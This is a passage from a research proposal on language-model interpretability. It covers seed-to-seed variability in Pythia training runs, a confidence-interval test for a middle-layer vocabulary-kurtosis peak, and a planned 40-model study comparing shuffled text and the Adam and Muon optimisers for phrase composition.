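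Most runs developed similarly. Probe accuracy on seven language tasks followed nearly the same course at every model size, with an average correlation of 0.99. But by the end of training, agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice questions was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models with similar average scores can therefore differ on many particular phrases.

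Two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs were unusual, with sudden rises in training loss and drops in performance. Van der Wal and colleagues identified them by looking for scores on four tasks that were more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten seeds. With so few runs, this rule can miss two equally bad ones on any one task. At most one of ten scores can be more than two standard deviations below their mean, because a second low score would pull down the mean and widen the spread. The loss curves provided a separate check.

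The runs also varied in when their weights changed. The researchers fitted a statistical model that divided training into phases using 14 summary statistics of the weights and biases. The 160-million-parameter models first changed phase at step 2,000 for every seed. Even excluding the two unusual runs, the 410-million-parameter models first changed phase at about step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps. Comparing models at a single early checkpoint could therefore make a difference in timing look like a difference in structure.

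These statistics don't include kurtosis, and they describe whole models, so they can't show how much a depth curve varies. Other work gives only partial evidence. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), attention heads that focus on the previous token appeared at similar checkpoints in every seed of the smallest Pythia model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed nine seeds of that model through all 154 checkpoints and added a test of modifiers and nouns, the kind of data a study of phrases needs. Individual neurons are much less repeatable. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across five seeds. A comparison of seeds should therefore use the distribution of kurtosis in each layer rather than match neurons one by one.

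#### When a peak counts as real

The unit of comparison has to be the training seed rather than the neuron. A layer may have thousands of neurons, but they all come from one training run, so they can't show whether another run would have the same peak.

For a 24-layer model, the expected peak can be fixed in advance from the curve that Avrahamy and colleagues found in OLMo-2-7B. Its middle peak, at layers 15 to 20 of 32, corresponds roughly to layers 11 to 15 of 24. Let $K_{a\text{–}b}$ be the average over layers $a$ to $b$ of each layer's median vocabulary kurtosis. The height of the peak is

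$$P = K_{11\text{–}15} - \max(K_{5\text{–}8},\ K_{18\text{–}21})$$

This is positive only if the middle layers score higher than the layers on both sides. It leaves out the last three layers, where a separate peak is likely. With $n$ seeds, an average height $\bar P$ and a standard deviation $s$ between seeds, the peak counts as real if

$$\bar P > \frac{t\,s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $t$ is the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. For ten seeds the right-hand side is $0.72s$, and for three seeds it is $2.48s$. If the average peak is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, ten seeds are enough to call it real (the threshold is 0.14), but three are not (0.50). A further requirement that $P$ be positive in at least nine of the ten seeds would prevent one extreme run from deciding the result.

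Passing this threshold would show that the peak is repeatable, but the peak could still come from the architecture and optimiser, which every seed shares, and have nothing to do with meaning.

### One study from start to finish

For the study, researchers would train 40 models with 24 layers and about 410 million parameters each, ten for every combination of text (normal or shuffled) and optimiser (Adam or Muon). Each of the ten seeds would set the same starting weights and document order in all four combinations, so researchers could compare models that began identically. Each model would train for 50,000 steps of about two million tokens. Conjecture saw attention weights in Pythia change shape around step 20,000 and other trends shift until about step 40,000, so a much shorter run might miss these changes.

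The researchers would choose the learning rate separately for each optimiser and compare Adam and Muon at the lowest loss that both reach on normal text. Losses on normal and shuffled text can't be meaningfully matched, so the researchers would compare models trained on the two kinds of text after the same number of steps.

The phrase tests would use 400 pairs of sentences with the same words, 400 pairs of single nouns, and 200 phrases at each of three levels of nesting, with controls of similar length. The main measure would be the change in phrase readiness across layers 9 to 16, the middle third:

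$$M = R(16) - R(8)$$

If readiness rose evenly from 0 to 1 over the 24 layers, $M$ would be about 0.33. The word "mostly" in the location claim suggests a threshold of 0.5.

For the two training controls, the measure would be

$$Q = P_{\text{changed}} - \tfrac{1}{2}P_{\text{original}}$$

which is negative when less than half of the peak survives the change. The original models are those trained with Adam on normal text. In the table, "interval" means the 95% confidence interval over seeds.

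| Claim | Support | Refutation | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases form mostly in the middle third | Interval for $M$ above 0.5, and the bin-and-fridge probe first succeeds in the same layers | Interval for $M$ below 0.5 | Any other result, or $R$ never reaches 0.8 |
| Each level of nesting takes extra layers | Interval above 0.5 layers per level | Interval between −0.5 and 0.5 | Any other result |
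| Vocabulary kurtosis peaks in the middle | Interval for $P$ above 0, with at least nine positive seeds | Interval for $P$ below 0 | Any other result |
| The peak depends on word order | Interval for $Q$ below 0 after shuffling | Interval for $Q$ above 0 | Interval includes 0, no real peak to begin with, or shuffled models pass the phrase test |
| The peak depends on the optimiser | Interval for $Q$ below 0 with Muon | Interval for $Q$ above 0 | Interval includes 0, or no real peak to begin with |

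If the claim about the middle third fails, the same calculation for the early and late thirds would show whether composition is concentrated in one of them instead. If phrases became ready but no third accounted for more than half of the change, that would support the view that composition is spread across the layers.

The link between kurtosis and composition would fail if the kurtosis peak remained after shuffling but the shuffled models scored near chance on the phrase test. It would also fail if the peak disappeared with Muon but phrases still formed in the same layers. The same criteria would apply separately to element-wise kurtosis, because an optimiser could change it without changing vocabulary kurtosis.

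The most likely practical problem is that models this small may interpret too few of the phrases correctly. The researchers would use only pairs that the unmodified model gets right, and would exclude any seed with fewer than 200 such pairs. If fewer than eight seeds remained, the phrase tests would be inconclusive. Larger public models would probably do better, but few are available in versions trained from different seeds.

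Some of the work needs no new training. The ten 410-million-parameter PolyPythias models have 24 layers each and public weights, so anyone could calculate $P$ for each model and see how much it varies. Measuring element-wise kurtosis would first require splitting their fused query, key and value matrices. Sinha and colleagues also released their models, so a researcher could compare kurtosis by depth after normal and shuffled training, although only in a 12-layer BERT-type model.
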